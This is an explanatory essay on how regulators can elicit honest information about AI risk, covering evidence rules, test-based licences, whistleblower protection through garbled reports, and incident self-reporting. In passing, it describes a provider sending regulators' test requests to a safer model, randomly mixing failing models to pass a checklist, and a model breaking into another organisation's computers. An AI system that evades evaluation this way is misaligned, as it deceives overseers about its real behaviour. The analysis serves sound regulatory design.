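An agent may still be able to lie undetected even if she has different evidence in every state. Suppose she can submit only one document. She has documents *a* and *b* in state 1, only *a* in state 2, and only *b* in state 3. If the rules require *a* as proof of state 1, she can falsely claim state 1 in state 2, and nobody has a document to refute it. If they require *b*, she can do the same in state 3. The problem disappears if she can submit both documents.

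Kartik and Tercieux also consider evidence that takes effort to produce. An employer wants to hire the ablest worker at a wage equal to that worker's productivity. Workers can take courses that teach nothing useful but take less effort for abler people. If the employer wants nobody to waste effort on courses in equilibrium, it can't fully implement this rule, because workers can all overstate their abilities and the courses don't give any of them a new way to profit by exposing the lie. A slight preference for honesty again makes it possible to implement any rule. Only one agent in each state needs to have this preference if there are at least three agents who disagree enough about outcomes.

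### Facts that become public after the decision

Facts that come out later may partly replace audits. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing public harm after its release, and the investigation then shows what the developer's tests had found. A $100 million fine in that case would deter lying without any audits. Adding random audits at a 5% rate raises the chance of discovery to 14.5%, so the fine can fall to about $69 million. If a model is restricted, the regulator doesn't learn whether it would have caused harm, but it doesn't need to, because developers have no reason to exaggerate the danger. The regulator can collect a fine after harm occurs only if the developer is still in business.

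*Implementation, Verification, and Detection* (Matsushima, 2015) shows that even a small fact revealed later can keep a whole group honest. In its example, each agent knows a number from 1 to 3, and one more number becomes public after the decision. Everyone knows that Ana's number differs from the public one, Ben's from Ana's, and Carol's from Ben's. The agents make a first report before they learn each other's numbers.

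Suppose Ana's number is 2. She knows that the public number will be 1 or 3. If she reports 1 and the public number turns out to be 1, this proves she lied, and she runs the same risk if she reports 3. If she reports 2, nobody can accuse her of lying. Any fine for a proven lie, however small, is therefore enough to keep her first report honest. Once Ana's report is reliable, the principal can use it to catch Ben if he lies, and then use Ben's report to catch Carol if she does. The public number therefore keeps Carol honest even though it isn't direct evidence about her number.

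The agents then learn the rest of the facts and report again. These second reports determine the outcome, and the first reports are the standard they are compared with. Matsushima uses the method he developed with Abreu. He asks each agent for several of these second reports at once, picks one set at random to decide the outcome, and fines the first agents to depart from the standard. The fines can be tiny, nobody pays them in equilibrium, and the agents need not be risk neutral.

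The chain breaks if Ben learns Ana's number too early. If hers is 1 and his is 2, he can safely report 3. Engineers who share an office would often be in this position. The method also needs some combinations of facts to be impossible, because otherwise no report could prove that another was false. Matsushima defends this assumption by noting that people tend to treat very rare events as impossible. That is a weak basis for a system meant to report rare accidents, because an honest agent would look like a liar if the "impossible" combination occurred.

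### Licences that depend on test results

Regulators can also run tests themselves, though the results are noisy. Singh and colleagues propose licences that limit a provider's earnings according to its test results, so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to earn back its entry fee under any of them. Every compliant provider should also be able to choose a licence under which it expects to earn more than the fee.

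Each model has a distribution of evidence, which gives the probability of each possible test result. Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. Convex means any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

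A provider can mix two models by sending each user's request to one of them at random. Its expected earnings under any licence are then the average of the two models' expected earnings. If neither model's expected earnings cover the fee, the mixture's don't either. So if the rule counts a mixture of two failing models as compliant, the regulator must either keep out a compliant provider or offer a licence that lets a failing one in.

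Checklists tend to cause this problem. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 80% of those about weapons, and the tests draw equally on both subjects:

| | Hacking requests refused | Weapons requests refused | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 95% | No |
| A or B at random | 82.5% | 82.5% | Yes |

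The provider has met both requirements without improving either model. The models that fail a given requirement form a convex set. But a model fails the checklist if it fails either requirement, and the union of the two sets is usually not convex, so a mixture of failing models can pass.

The regulator can close the gaps by treating every mixture of failing models as non-compliant. Here that means rejecting any model that refuses 90% or less of dangerous requests on average across the two subjects. This rule excludes a model that refuses 85% on each subject, even though that model passes the original checklist. A threshold low enough to admit it would also admit some models that fail badly on one subject. Requiring an average above 84%, for instance, would admit a model that refuses every request about hacking but only 69% of those about weapons.

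A regulator can easily turn a threshold for an average into a licence. Singh and colleagues let the provider bet on its own model. Suppose the rule requires an average refusal rate above 90%, and the provider chooses a bet that raises the licence's value by 2% each time the model refuses a dangerous request and cuts it by 18% each time it doesn't. The value starts at the entry fee. On average, it grows by 1% per test at a refusal rate of 95%, stays the same at 90% and shrinks by 1% at 85%. The regulator also caps the licence's value, which can only reduce its expected value for a failing provider. With a cap of 16 times the fee, a provider whose model has a 95% refusal rate will usually reach the cap within 500 tests.

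Singh and colleagues tested both parts of the theory in experiments. In a simulation, a regulator prohibited three distributions of evidence but not mixtures of them. A provider that mixed the three at random got a profitable licence. When the regulator also prohibited the mixtures, the provider did not participate.

Another experiment used two image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so one classifier learned to rely on the background. The other relied on it less. After 300 calibration pictures, the second classifier's licence rose to the cap of 250, against a fee of 15, while the first never recovered the fee. Almost all the difference came from unusual pictures, such as water birds on land, because easy pictures hardly distinguish a good model from a bad one.

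These licences can only deter a failing provider from releasing a model, and they do so only if the provider knows roughly how its model will perform and cares about what the licence pays on average. A company that expects to gain $10 million from investors by entering the market may pay the fee even if it expects to lose money on the licence itself. The tests must also reach the system that customers use, because a provider that recognises test requests can send them to a safer model.

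## Informants who fear retaliation

An engineer would probably know if her company was sending a regulator's test requests to a safer model than the one its customers use. But she may have no proof, and her employer can dismiss her if it suspects her of talking. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014 working paper, final version 2019) studies how a regulator can still learn from someone in her position. Her employer threatens her in advance so that she never reports, whereas the angry buyers in the challenge experiments retaliated after the event.

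### A threat that costs nothing

The model has a regulator, a firm and an engineer, who act in this order:

1. The regulator announces how likely it is to intervene if the engineer reports concealment, and how likely if she doesn't.
2. The firm decides whether to conceal a dangerous test result. It also tells the engineer how it will punish her if the regulator intervenes.
3. The engineer, who knows whether the firm is concealing anything, reports privately to the regulator.
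4. The regulator intervenes at the rate it announced, and the firm carries out its threat if it has to.

The firm never sees the report. It sees only whether the regulator intervenes.

Suppose concealment is worth 5 to the firm, and an intervention costs the firm 10 if it is concealing something and nothing if it is honest. The engineer values an intervention against a concealing firm at 3. The firm can threaten to punish her after any intervention, with a loss to her of slightly more than 3. Carrying out the threat would cost the firm 20, perhaps in lawsuits and lost staff.

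If the regulator intervenes with probability 0.8 after a report and never otherwise, the engineer says nothing under the firm's threat, because an intervention would leave her worse off. The regulator therefore never intervenes, and the firm keeps the full 5 without having to punish anyone.

Suppose the regulator also intervenes with probability 0.2 when it has received no report. The threat still silences the engineer, because she wants to make an intervention as unlikely as possible. But if the regulator intervenes anyway, the firm loses 10 and spends another 20 punishing an engineer who said nothing. Concealment yields an expected 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −1, so the firm does better by being honest.

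| The firm's average payoff | No intervention without a report | Intervention with probability 0.2 without a report |
|---|---|---|
| Conceals, makes no threat | −3 | −3 |
| Conceals, threatens the engineer | 5 | −1 |
| Is honest | 0 | 0 |

Economists call this deliberate randomness garbling. It makes the threat expensive because the firm can no longer be sure that silence will prevent an intervention. In this example, the regulator has to intervene in at least half of the cases with a report and at least a sixth of the cases without one.

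A regulator may even do better by ignoring some reports. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example, an intervention is worth 4 to an informant who reported the wrongdoing and 1 to one who kept quiet, and the wrongdoer loses 20 for each unit of punishment. The effective policy that requires the least intervention is to act on 50% of reports and to intervene about 5.2% of the time without a report. If the regulator acted on every report, a milder threat would silence the informant, and the regulator would have to raise the rate of intervention without a report to about 5.4%.

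Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer an anecdote from British accounting. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated a company's accounts only if it received a credible complaint. It then began investigating a significant number of companies each year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. A company's auditor is well placed to complain but would lose a client if the company found out, and the routine investigations may have made it harder for companies to infer that their auditor had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the story only suggestive and accept that it has other explanations.

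The policy can backfire if interventions hurt honest firms. If an honest firm loses 6 from each one, honesty yields −1.2 and concealment −1, so the random interventions encourage the firm to conceal. In the example, the policy encourages honesty only if this loss is below 5.

The firm might bribe the engineer instead of threatening her. Suppose it pays her slightly more than 3 whenever the regulator does not intervene. She again stays silent, and concealment is worth about 5 − 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.6 to the firm. The regulator would have to raise its second rate to about 0.3 to make concealment unprofitable again. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mostly assume that firms rely on punishment, and give conditions under which a firm would not pay for silence. Bribes are usually more expensive than threats because the firm has to pay whenever the regulator does not intervene.

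### Inferring wrongdoing from reports alone

A regulator that receives no reports can't tell whether firms are honest or engineers are afraid to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under any single policy, any number of reports is consistent with any amount of wrongdoing. The regulator can learn more by trying different policies on different groups of firms, as long as it keeps the same ratio between how often it intervenes after a report and how often it intervenes without one.

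If it doubles both rates, it doubles everything the engineer can gain or lose from her choice of report, so she makes the same choice. The firm's comparison between silencing her and letting her speak doesn't change either. Reports can therefore change only if the firm has changed its conduct. If 30% of engineers report concealment when the rates are 0.4 and 0.2, and 12% do when the rates are 0.8 and 0.4, the share of firms concealing something has fallen by at least 18 percentage points.

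The firm in the example shows why the ratio matters. At rates of 0.4 and 0.2, it conceals the result and lets the engineer report, because concealment then yields 1 and threatening her into silence would reduce that to −1. At 0.8 and 0.4, the firm becomes honest and her reports stop. They would also stop if the regulator kept the first rate at 0.4 and cut the second to 0.1, because the firm would then do better by threatening her. The firm would still be concealing the result, but the regulator could not tell this from the lack of reports.

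Chassang and Padró i Miquel derive a rule of thumb from this. The regulator should first bring the two rates close enough together for people to complain, and then raise both in proportion until complaints fall. The order matters because the comparison gives only a minimum. If the regulator starts with rates of 0.4 and 0.1 and doubles both, the firm stops concealing, but the regulator receives no complaints before or after, so it learns nothing.

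The method also needs many similar firms. A regulator of a few large AI developers would have too few to compare, though it might vary its policy across teams within each developer.

### Garbling the answers themselves

A regulator may find it hard to defend ignoring real complaints while investigating firms that nobody has complained about. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest randomly altering reports as the system records them, so that the regulator can act on every complaint it sees. For example, the system could record a complaint for 80% of engineers who report concealment and 20% of those who don't. If it records complaints for 32% of engineers, the regulator can work out that (32 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 20% reported concealment, without knowing which ones.

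The idea resembles randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. The interviewer asks people to roll a die in private, answer "yes" if it shows 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. If 40% say "yes", about 10% have something to admit. A "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone if people follow the instructions.

Respondents who are told to say "yes" if they roll a 1 often don't. Frightened respondents can still say "no", and as more of them do, a "yes" becomes more incriminating. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes this "soft" garbling, which depends on respondents following the instruction, from "hard" garbling, in which the survey system changes the answers and respondents can't prevent it.

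They tested hard garbling with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers at two factories by phone, with a response rate of 63%, and assigned them at random to nine versions of the survey. The standard version asked directly whether the worker's supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them. Other versions added one or more of these changes:

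- The system automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints.
- The interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust.
- The interviewer did not ask for the worker's team or the supervisor's name.

Hard garbling had by far the largest effect. The estimates below correct for the automatic complaints:

| | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Estimated share reporting it under hard garbling |
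|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 7.7% |

The other two changes had positive but weak effects. Garbling increased reports of threats much more among men than among women.

Boudreau and colleagues also estimated how sexual harassment was spread across teams, which averaged seven workers in this part of the data. About 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported it, so the company could hardly solve the problem by dismissing a few supervisors. Because only 8% of those teams had a second victim, a company that waited for two people to accuse the same supervisor would miss most cases.

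Boudreau and colleagues could not observe the harassment, and deniability also protects people who make false claims, so higher reporting does not prove accuracy. But other evidence suggests that harassment is heavily underreported when workers are asked directly. In an earlier survey of garment workers in their communities, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment at work, but only 1% said they had experienced it.

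Garbling also makes small numbers unreliable, because a chance excess of automatic complaints can obscure the real ones. Boudreau and colleagues reduce this error by fixing the number of automatic complaints in advance, sometimes for each team. But a leak of that number would then reveal more. If a supervisor knew that the system had created exactly one complaint in a team and saw two, he would know that somebody had complained.

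### What an inspection gives away

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an auditor who keeps every report confidential but whose audits are visible to the organisations being audited. If only three engineers knew about a test result and the auditor then audits that test, the developer will suspect those three.

Richter and Kusner want to limit what the developer can learn from the whole sequence of audits. They require that adding or removing one report changes the probability of any set of audit decisions by at most a small number, *δ*. Then, even if the developer knows about every other report, seeing the audits raises its chance of correctly guessing whether an engineer filed this one by at most *δ*/2.

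This is much stricter than Chassang and Padró i Miquel's standard. In the retaliation example, a report raises the probability of intervention from 0.2 to 0.8, a difference of 0.6. The regulator accepts that an intervention makes the engineer look suspicious, as long as threatening her is not worthwhile. A smaller *δ* protects her better but makes her report less useful.

Randomised response performs badly under the stricter standard. Suppose an auditor chooses one of ten teams, sometimes at random and otherwise by picking the one with the most reports. Always choosing at random would select the most-reported team 10% of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that with *δ* = 0.05, the mixed method selects it at most 15% of the time.

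One proposed method keeps a running count of the reports about each team, adds random noise to the counts, and audits the team with the highest result. The noise needed grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of audits, so a team that keeps attracting more reports than the others will eventually stand out. In simulations, this method did substantially better than randomised response. But it depends on many people reporting the same team, because by design a single report about a single incident hardly affects what the auditor does.

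A separate reason for the inspection can also give an informant cover. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) argues that a reporting system should let the authorities justify any intervention on grounds independent of the report. For example, a regulator that already inspects developers after every major release could use a tip to decide what to look at during the next visit.

### When there are several possible accusers

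Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, show that having more witnesses can make it harder to establish the truth if the punishment is severe. Suppose a manager could hide either or both of two test results, each known to a different engineer. A judge dismisses the manager if the engineers' reports make it likely enough that he hid at least one. An engineer who accuses the manager suffers retaliation if he keeps his job, and either engineer may have a private grudge against him.

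If one accusation were enough for dismissal, a severe punishment would stop the manager from ever hiding anything. The judge would then have no reason to believe an accusation and would never dismiss him. So in equilibrium the manager loses his job only if both engineers accuse him, and he responds by hiding at most one result.

An engineer who knows of a hidden result infers that her colleague probably doesn't know of another, so she expects to be the only one reporting and to face retaliation. An engineer who has seen nothing wrong thinks it more likely that her colleague has, so if she has a grudge, she is more willing to add a false accusation. As the punishment grows, honest and malicious accusations become almost indistinguishable.

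In an earlier version, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019), Pei and Strulovici calculate that the reports can become so uninformative that the judge reaches the standard of proof only if the manager was already that likely to be guilty before the reports. If the judge requires 90% certainty, the manager hides a result about 90% of the time. With a single engineer, by contrast, heavier punishment makes her report more informative and the offence rarer.

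Pei and Strulovici consider several remedies:

- The judge can treat each accusation separately. The manager then has no reason to limit himself to one offence, so what one engineer has seen says nothing about the other. This can look unfair afterwards. Someone who is 80% likely to be guilty of each of two independent offences is 96% likely to be guilty of at least one, but goes free if the standard is 90%.
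- A milder punishment can make a single accusation sufficient at least some of the time. Fewer managers then offend, although those who do offend more often.
- The authorities can pay an engineer who is the only one to accuse the manager, to make up for the retaliation. This is costly and gives the manager and the engineers a reason to collude.

#### Why the timing of an accusation matters

In *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, Lee and Suen (2018) reach a more hopeful conclusion about cases with several accusers, because they assume that offenders tend to repeat their offences. Their model concerns sexual misconduct without physical evidence. In the model, true victims and false accusers face the same burdens and want the person arrested equally, and the police act only if there are two accusations.

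A victim thinks it fairly likely that the offender has hurt or will hurt someone else, who may come forward if she speaks first. A false accuser is less confident of finding support. In one of Lee and Suen's examples, a guilty person hurts someone with probability 0.3 in each of two periods, and an innocent person meets a potential false accuser with probability 0.1. About 22% of victims then report at once, compared with 8% of false accusers. People who wait until someone else has spoken are more likely to be false accusers than those who report at once, so a delayed accusation is somewhat less credible, although many are true.

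Whether witnesses strengthen or weaken each other's reports therefore depends on why the offence occurred. If a developer hides bad results out of habit, an engineer who sees one can expect that colleagues have seen others, as in Lee and Suen's model. If the developer carefully hides only the result that matters most, her colleagues probably haven't seen others, as in Pei and Strulovici's model.

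#### Information escrows

Victims could avoid the risk of speaking first if nobody saw their accusations until enough victims had come forward. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed such a system in 2012 and called it an information escrow. By 2017, eight American universities had adopted one called Callisto, which can hold a student's accusation until another student names the same person. *SeCritMass* (2024) describes a version that uses encryption to keep the authorities from reading the testimony until enough people have signed.

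Lee and Suen show that an escrow can make accusations less credible. Filing has almost no consequences for the accuser until there is a match, so in their model every victim and every false accuser files immediately. In the example above, a matched pair of accusations is (0.3/0.1)² = 9 times as likely against a guilty person as against an innocent one. Without the escrow, two prompt accusations are about 24 times as likely, because victims are more willing than false accusers to speak first. If 10% of suspects are guilty, a matched pair in the escrow raises the probability of guilt to 50%, while two prompt accusations without it raise the probability to about 73%.

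If the university acts only when it is at least 60% sure, a pair of reports from the escrow is never enough, so nobody files. If 50% is enough, the escrow catches every offender with two victims, while open reporting catches only about 40% of them because often neither victim dares to speak first.

An escrow cannot help a sole witness. Most of the Bangladeshi victims were the only victim in their team, and an engineer who alone saw a safety incident would never get a match. She could still use an escrow to report a recurring practice, such as pressure to change test results.

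### Rewards and protection for AI employees

Rewards do little on their own if the employer can threaten unlimited punishment. In the first version of the retaliation example, where the regulator acts only on reports, the firm could counter a reward of 100 by threatening a punishment of more than 103, and it would still never have to carry out the threat. Rewards work when the employer's ability to punish is limited. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in future earnings by reporting, and the developer faces a fine of $30 million. A 10% share of the fine is worth $3 million, so a risk-neutral engineer would report if she thought the chance of a fine was above two-thirds. With a 30% share, she would report if she thought the chance was above 22%.

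Legal protection can also reduce the need for random interventions. If the law raises the firm's cost of punishing the engineer from 20 to 40, the regulator needs to intervene without a report only 10% of the time instead of 17%. But if the regulator acts only on reports, raising this cost has no effect, because the firm's threat keeps the engineer silent, so the firm never has to punish her.

The European Union's Whistleblower Protection Directive requires confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation, and the EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Richter and Kusner note that such rules typically protect the channel but offer no formal guarantee about what an employer can infer from the investigation that follows. An engineer's concern may also fall outside the Act, since a company can take serious risks without breaking it.

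#### Evidence from 30 cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what happened to whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the cases at random from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They used interviews and press reports to record 58 details about each case, and gave a range where the sources did not settle a question.

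Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and the careers of 43–57% suffered. Four received death threats. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, even though rewards were rarely available.

An AI engineer can't estimate her own risk from these figures. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample covers only people who came forward successfully, most of them famous. It leaves out people who stayed silent out of fear and those whose reports led nowhere. With only 30 cases, chance alone could shift the retaliation figure by about 18 percentage points either way. A 1984 study cited by Lee and Suen found a similar rate among less prominent people, with 62% of 86 state employees reporting retaliation after they responded to harassment.

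The sample is even weaker evidence of how well rewards would work, because it can't show how many silent employees would have spoken for money. Beri and Baker base their case for rewards partly on economic research and on the record of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They suggest similarly paying AI whistleblowers 10–30% of any penalty. This would pay nothing for reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, because there would be no penalty to share.

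Beri and Baker also recommend anonymous reporting through a lawyer or an online platform, advice for people unsure whether they have seen a violation, and special visas for whistleblowers from abroad. Only 13% of the people in the sample had reported anonymously, though they think the sample's focus on famous cases explains much of this.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. Someone who has already complained to her manager under her own name gains little from later using a system that garbles reports, because the company knows whom to suspect. An AI whistleblower office would therefore have to reach employees before they raise a concern internally, or the law would have to protect internal complaints too.

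How investigators work can also affect whether colleagues support her. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), about Britain's National Health Service, warns against treating a report from the start as an accusation against the whole team. It recommends that investigators first establish whether the problem is individual or systemic, and keep what witnesses say about others separate from any inquiry into the witnesses' own conduct.

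### False and malicious reports

Protections for honest informants also protect dishonest ones. Suppose the engineer in the retaliation example has a grudge and would enjoy an intervention even if the firm were honest. Suppose also that an honest firm loses 4 from each intervention. She now reports the firm whatever it does, so an honest firm loses an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If it threatened her, it would lose 0.2 × 24 = 4.8. Concealment with a threat still yields −1, so the firm becomes dishonest because an honest firm loses more than that whether or not it threatens her.

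To prevent this, the regulator has to reduce the cost of an intervention to an honest firm to below 1.25, compared with 5 when the engineer reports only real concealment. This favours interventions that begin by checking the facts and impose penalties only if the check finds something. Garbling also requires interventions that are easy on honest firms, because many of them will face one. If 10% of firms are concealing something and every engineer reports honestly, intervention rates of 0.8 and 0.2 mean that 69% of interventions fall on honest firms.

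Malicious reports can also make the trend in complaints misleading. In an example from Chassang and Padró i Miquel, a regulator intervenes more often and gives informants better cover. The share of informants who complain then falls from 70% to 30%, even though wrongdoing rises from zero to 30%. Their rule for comparing policies with the same ratio of intervention rates still holds when some informants are malicious.

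Pei and Strulovici find that some risk of retaliation can help make reports informative by discouraging false ones. They object to keeping accusations hidden until there are two, because people could then make false accusations at no risk. But retaliation by an employer is a poor way to discourage false reports, since a company has the strongest reason to punish reports that are true and damaging.

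Paying rewards only for confirmed violations screens out more false tips, but not all of them. If investigators wrongly confirm 5% of false tips, a $3 million reward makes a false tip worth $150,000 on average. A penalty for false tips could offset this, but it would also frighten an honest engineer who is only 70% sure of what she saw. The penalty would therefore have to apply only to tips that investigators can show are deliberate lies.

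## Companies reporting their own safety incidents

Engineers would have less need to risk their careers by reporting their employers if companies reported their own safety incidents. These are events in which an AI system causes serious harm, comes close to causing it or escapes its limits. The company is often the first to know about them. For example, a developer may learn from its logs, before the victim notices, that a model has broken into another organisation's computers. Many regulators therefore ask companies to report themselves and offer a lower penalty to those that do.

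### When a company gains by confessing

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the basic condition. A company that reports an incident pays a sanction *r*. If it stays silent, the regulator discovers the incident with probability *p* and imposes a larger sanction *s*. A risk-neutral company reports if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

Rearranging the earlier audit condition gives the most a company will pay to confess. With a 5% chance of discovery and a $200 million fine, that is $10 million. A risk-averse company would pay a little more to avoid risking the fine.

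A discount for confessing shouldn't encourage carelessness. A company that keeps quiet about an incident already expects to lose 10 on average, so charging it 10 for a report leaves the incident as costly as before. The regulator also saves money, because it only has to audit companies that report nothing. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 companies have an incident and each audit costs $500,000. Auditing 5% of all the companies costs $25 million. If the 200 confess, auditing 5% of the other 800 costs $20 million.

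*Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), a discussion paper on American environmental policy, finds that self-reporting reduces inspection costs but doesn't eliminate them, because the threat of discovery has to remain credible. Audits can also be mistaken, and Kaplow and Shavell point out that once every guilty company has confessed, any company punished for a false report is innocent.

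The right discount depends on what the regulator already knows. If the full fine is 200, a company with a 5% chance of discovery will pay up to 10 to confess, so it needs a discount of 190. If an investigator finds a lead and the chance rises to 50%, a discount of 100 is enough. Kaplow and Shavell likewise recommend giving criminal suspects a large reduction if they confess while the police have little evidence and a small one if they wait.

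Kaplow and Shavell don't account for the cost of handling reports until late in their article. With the figures above, self-reporting saves the regulator money only if each report costs less than about $26,000 to process. A safety regulator may be willing to pay more, since a prompt report can limit the damage, as in Kaplow and Shavell's example of toxic spills.

They also ask why many people do not confess in practice. The discount may be too small, or people may not realise they have broken a rule. Others know their offence is unusually hard to detect. Suppose one developer's model left traces on a customer's server, so the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out. Another developer's model misbehaved only on internal systems, where the chance is 1%. The first developer will pay up to 20 to confess and the second only 2. If *r* is 8, only the first confesses, so the regulator hears about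 the incident it was more likely to discover anyway.

### Lawsuits and lost customers

A regulator controls its own fines but not how customers, investors and courts respond when a company reports an incident. Suppose news of an incident costs the developer 15 in lawsuits and lost sales, whoever reveals it. Reporting then costs *r* + 15, while silence costs an average of 0.05 × (200 + 15) = 10.75, so the developer stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine (*r* = 0).

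Waiving the fine would be enough to get the developer to report if the regulator raised the chance of discovery to about 7%, or raised the fine for concealment to 285. The regulator could also keep the report confidential. If confidentiality cuts the private cost of reporting to 3, the developer will report even if it faces a sanction of up to 7.75 for doing so.

Too much leniency would weaken developers' incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and prevents an incident that would otherwise happen with probability 0.2. The developer pays for it only if an incident would cost the company at least 5. With confidential reports and no sanction, an incident costs only 3, so the developer skips the safeguard and reports any incident that happens. A sanction between 2 and 7.75 leads the developer to both adopt the safeguard and report incidents. To find that range, the regulator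 has to know how much publicity would harm the company, which varies between companies.

Publishing reports also avoids this problem. If the regulator charges nothing but publishes every report, silence still costs the developer an average of 10.75, so the developer buys the safeguard. But it then never reports the incidents that happen despite the safeguard, so other developers can't learn from them.

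### How aviation encourages reports

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

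Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA. Its analysts may contact the sender for details. They then remove anything that would identify the people involved and add the report to a public database. The FAA is not allowed to use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime.

Reporting also protects a pilot if the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way, such as from radar records. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it does not apply to pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA returns a strip from the report form, which the pilot can use to prove they filed in time.

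These rules change the comparison that Kaplow and Shavell describe. A confession to the FAA would replace a possible penalty with a certain one. A report to NASA brings no penalty, doesn't make discovery more likely, and cancels the punishment if the FAA finds out anyway. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 and the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out. Filing a report then saves the pilot $1,000 on average. A pilot who is eligible for the waiver gains by reporting even if discovery is unlikely, as long as the form takes little effort.

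Even with immunity, pilots have a strong reason to fly carefully because they are on board. An AI developer's staff usually aren't in comparable danger from their own models, so the same immunity might weaken their precautions more. Removing names from reports also works less well for a handful of developers than for hundreds of thousands of pilots, because others in the industry could often guess whose model was involved.

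The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 combines protection with a duty to report. People who work in aviation must report certain events within 72 hours, usually to their own organisation, which then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. If the event reveals a safety risk, the organisation must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months.

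The regulation bars employers from using a report against an employee, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National authorities generally do not punish unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report, although criminal law may still apply. Both aviation systems mainly protect individuals, while a company that reports itself also has to worry about its licence and its share price.

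### Does leniency bring in more reports?

In the 1990s, several firms told American regulators about illegal emissions they had discovered in their own operations and were fined heavily for them. This gave other firms a reason not to look for violations. An internal audit produces documents that a court can demand or a disgruntled employee can leak, so it may make a violation more likely to be exposed even if the firm doesn't report it.

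The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded with an audit policy in 1995. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes its terms as revised in 2000. The EPA divides a fine into one part for the seriousness of the violation and another for what the firm saved by breaking the rules. It waives the first part if the firm found the violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 21 days and corrected it within 60. If the firm found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The firm still pays the second part in both cases, so breaking the rules still costs it money.

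The EPA pointed to wide use of the policy as evidence of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 sites. Pfaff and Sanchirico checked what these firms had confessed to. They compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement from 1994 to 1999:

| | Ordinary enforcement | Audit policy |
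|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 17.0% | 91.5% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 83.0% | 8.5% |

In one group of 600 disclosed violations, 511 came from a single telephone company that had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines that the EPA would have imposed without the policy were also lower for self-reported violations, which suggests that these violations were less serious.

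The policy explains part of the difference because it excludes violations that caused or may cause serious harm. The figures also can't show how many firms would have confessed without the policy. But they fit the theory's prediction that leniency leads firms to report the violations they lose least by admitting. A large number of reports could be a misleading measure of success for a regulator of dangerous technology.

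About half the American states went further than the EPA and gave companies immunity or the right to keep their audits out of court. A survey of facilities, discussed in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws …* (Stoner and Miller, 1999), found that these laws made no difference to how much companies audited themselves or reported violations. Stoner and Miller worked at the EPA, which opposed many of these laws, but the survey came from an association of state legislatures.

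Enforcement may matter more than the size of the discount, but research on the EPA's policy is divided. Some studies find that recent inspections make a firm more likely to report itself, and others find no such effect. A discount also gives a company little reason to report if it doubts it will receive it. Firms complained that the policy was only a guideline, so they couldn't enforce the promised discount, and that the EPA might still refer them for prosecution.

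### What the AI laws ask for

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended that governments collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, because even perfectly designed safety rules could not prevent every serious failure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already required developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, and California and New York enacted their own reporting requirements late in 2025.

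#### California

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under its section on incidents, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

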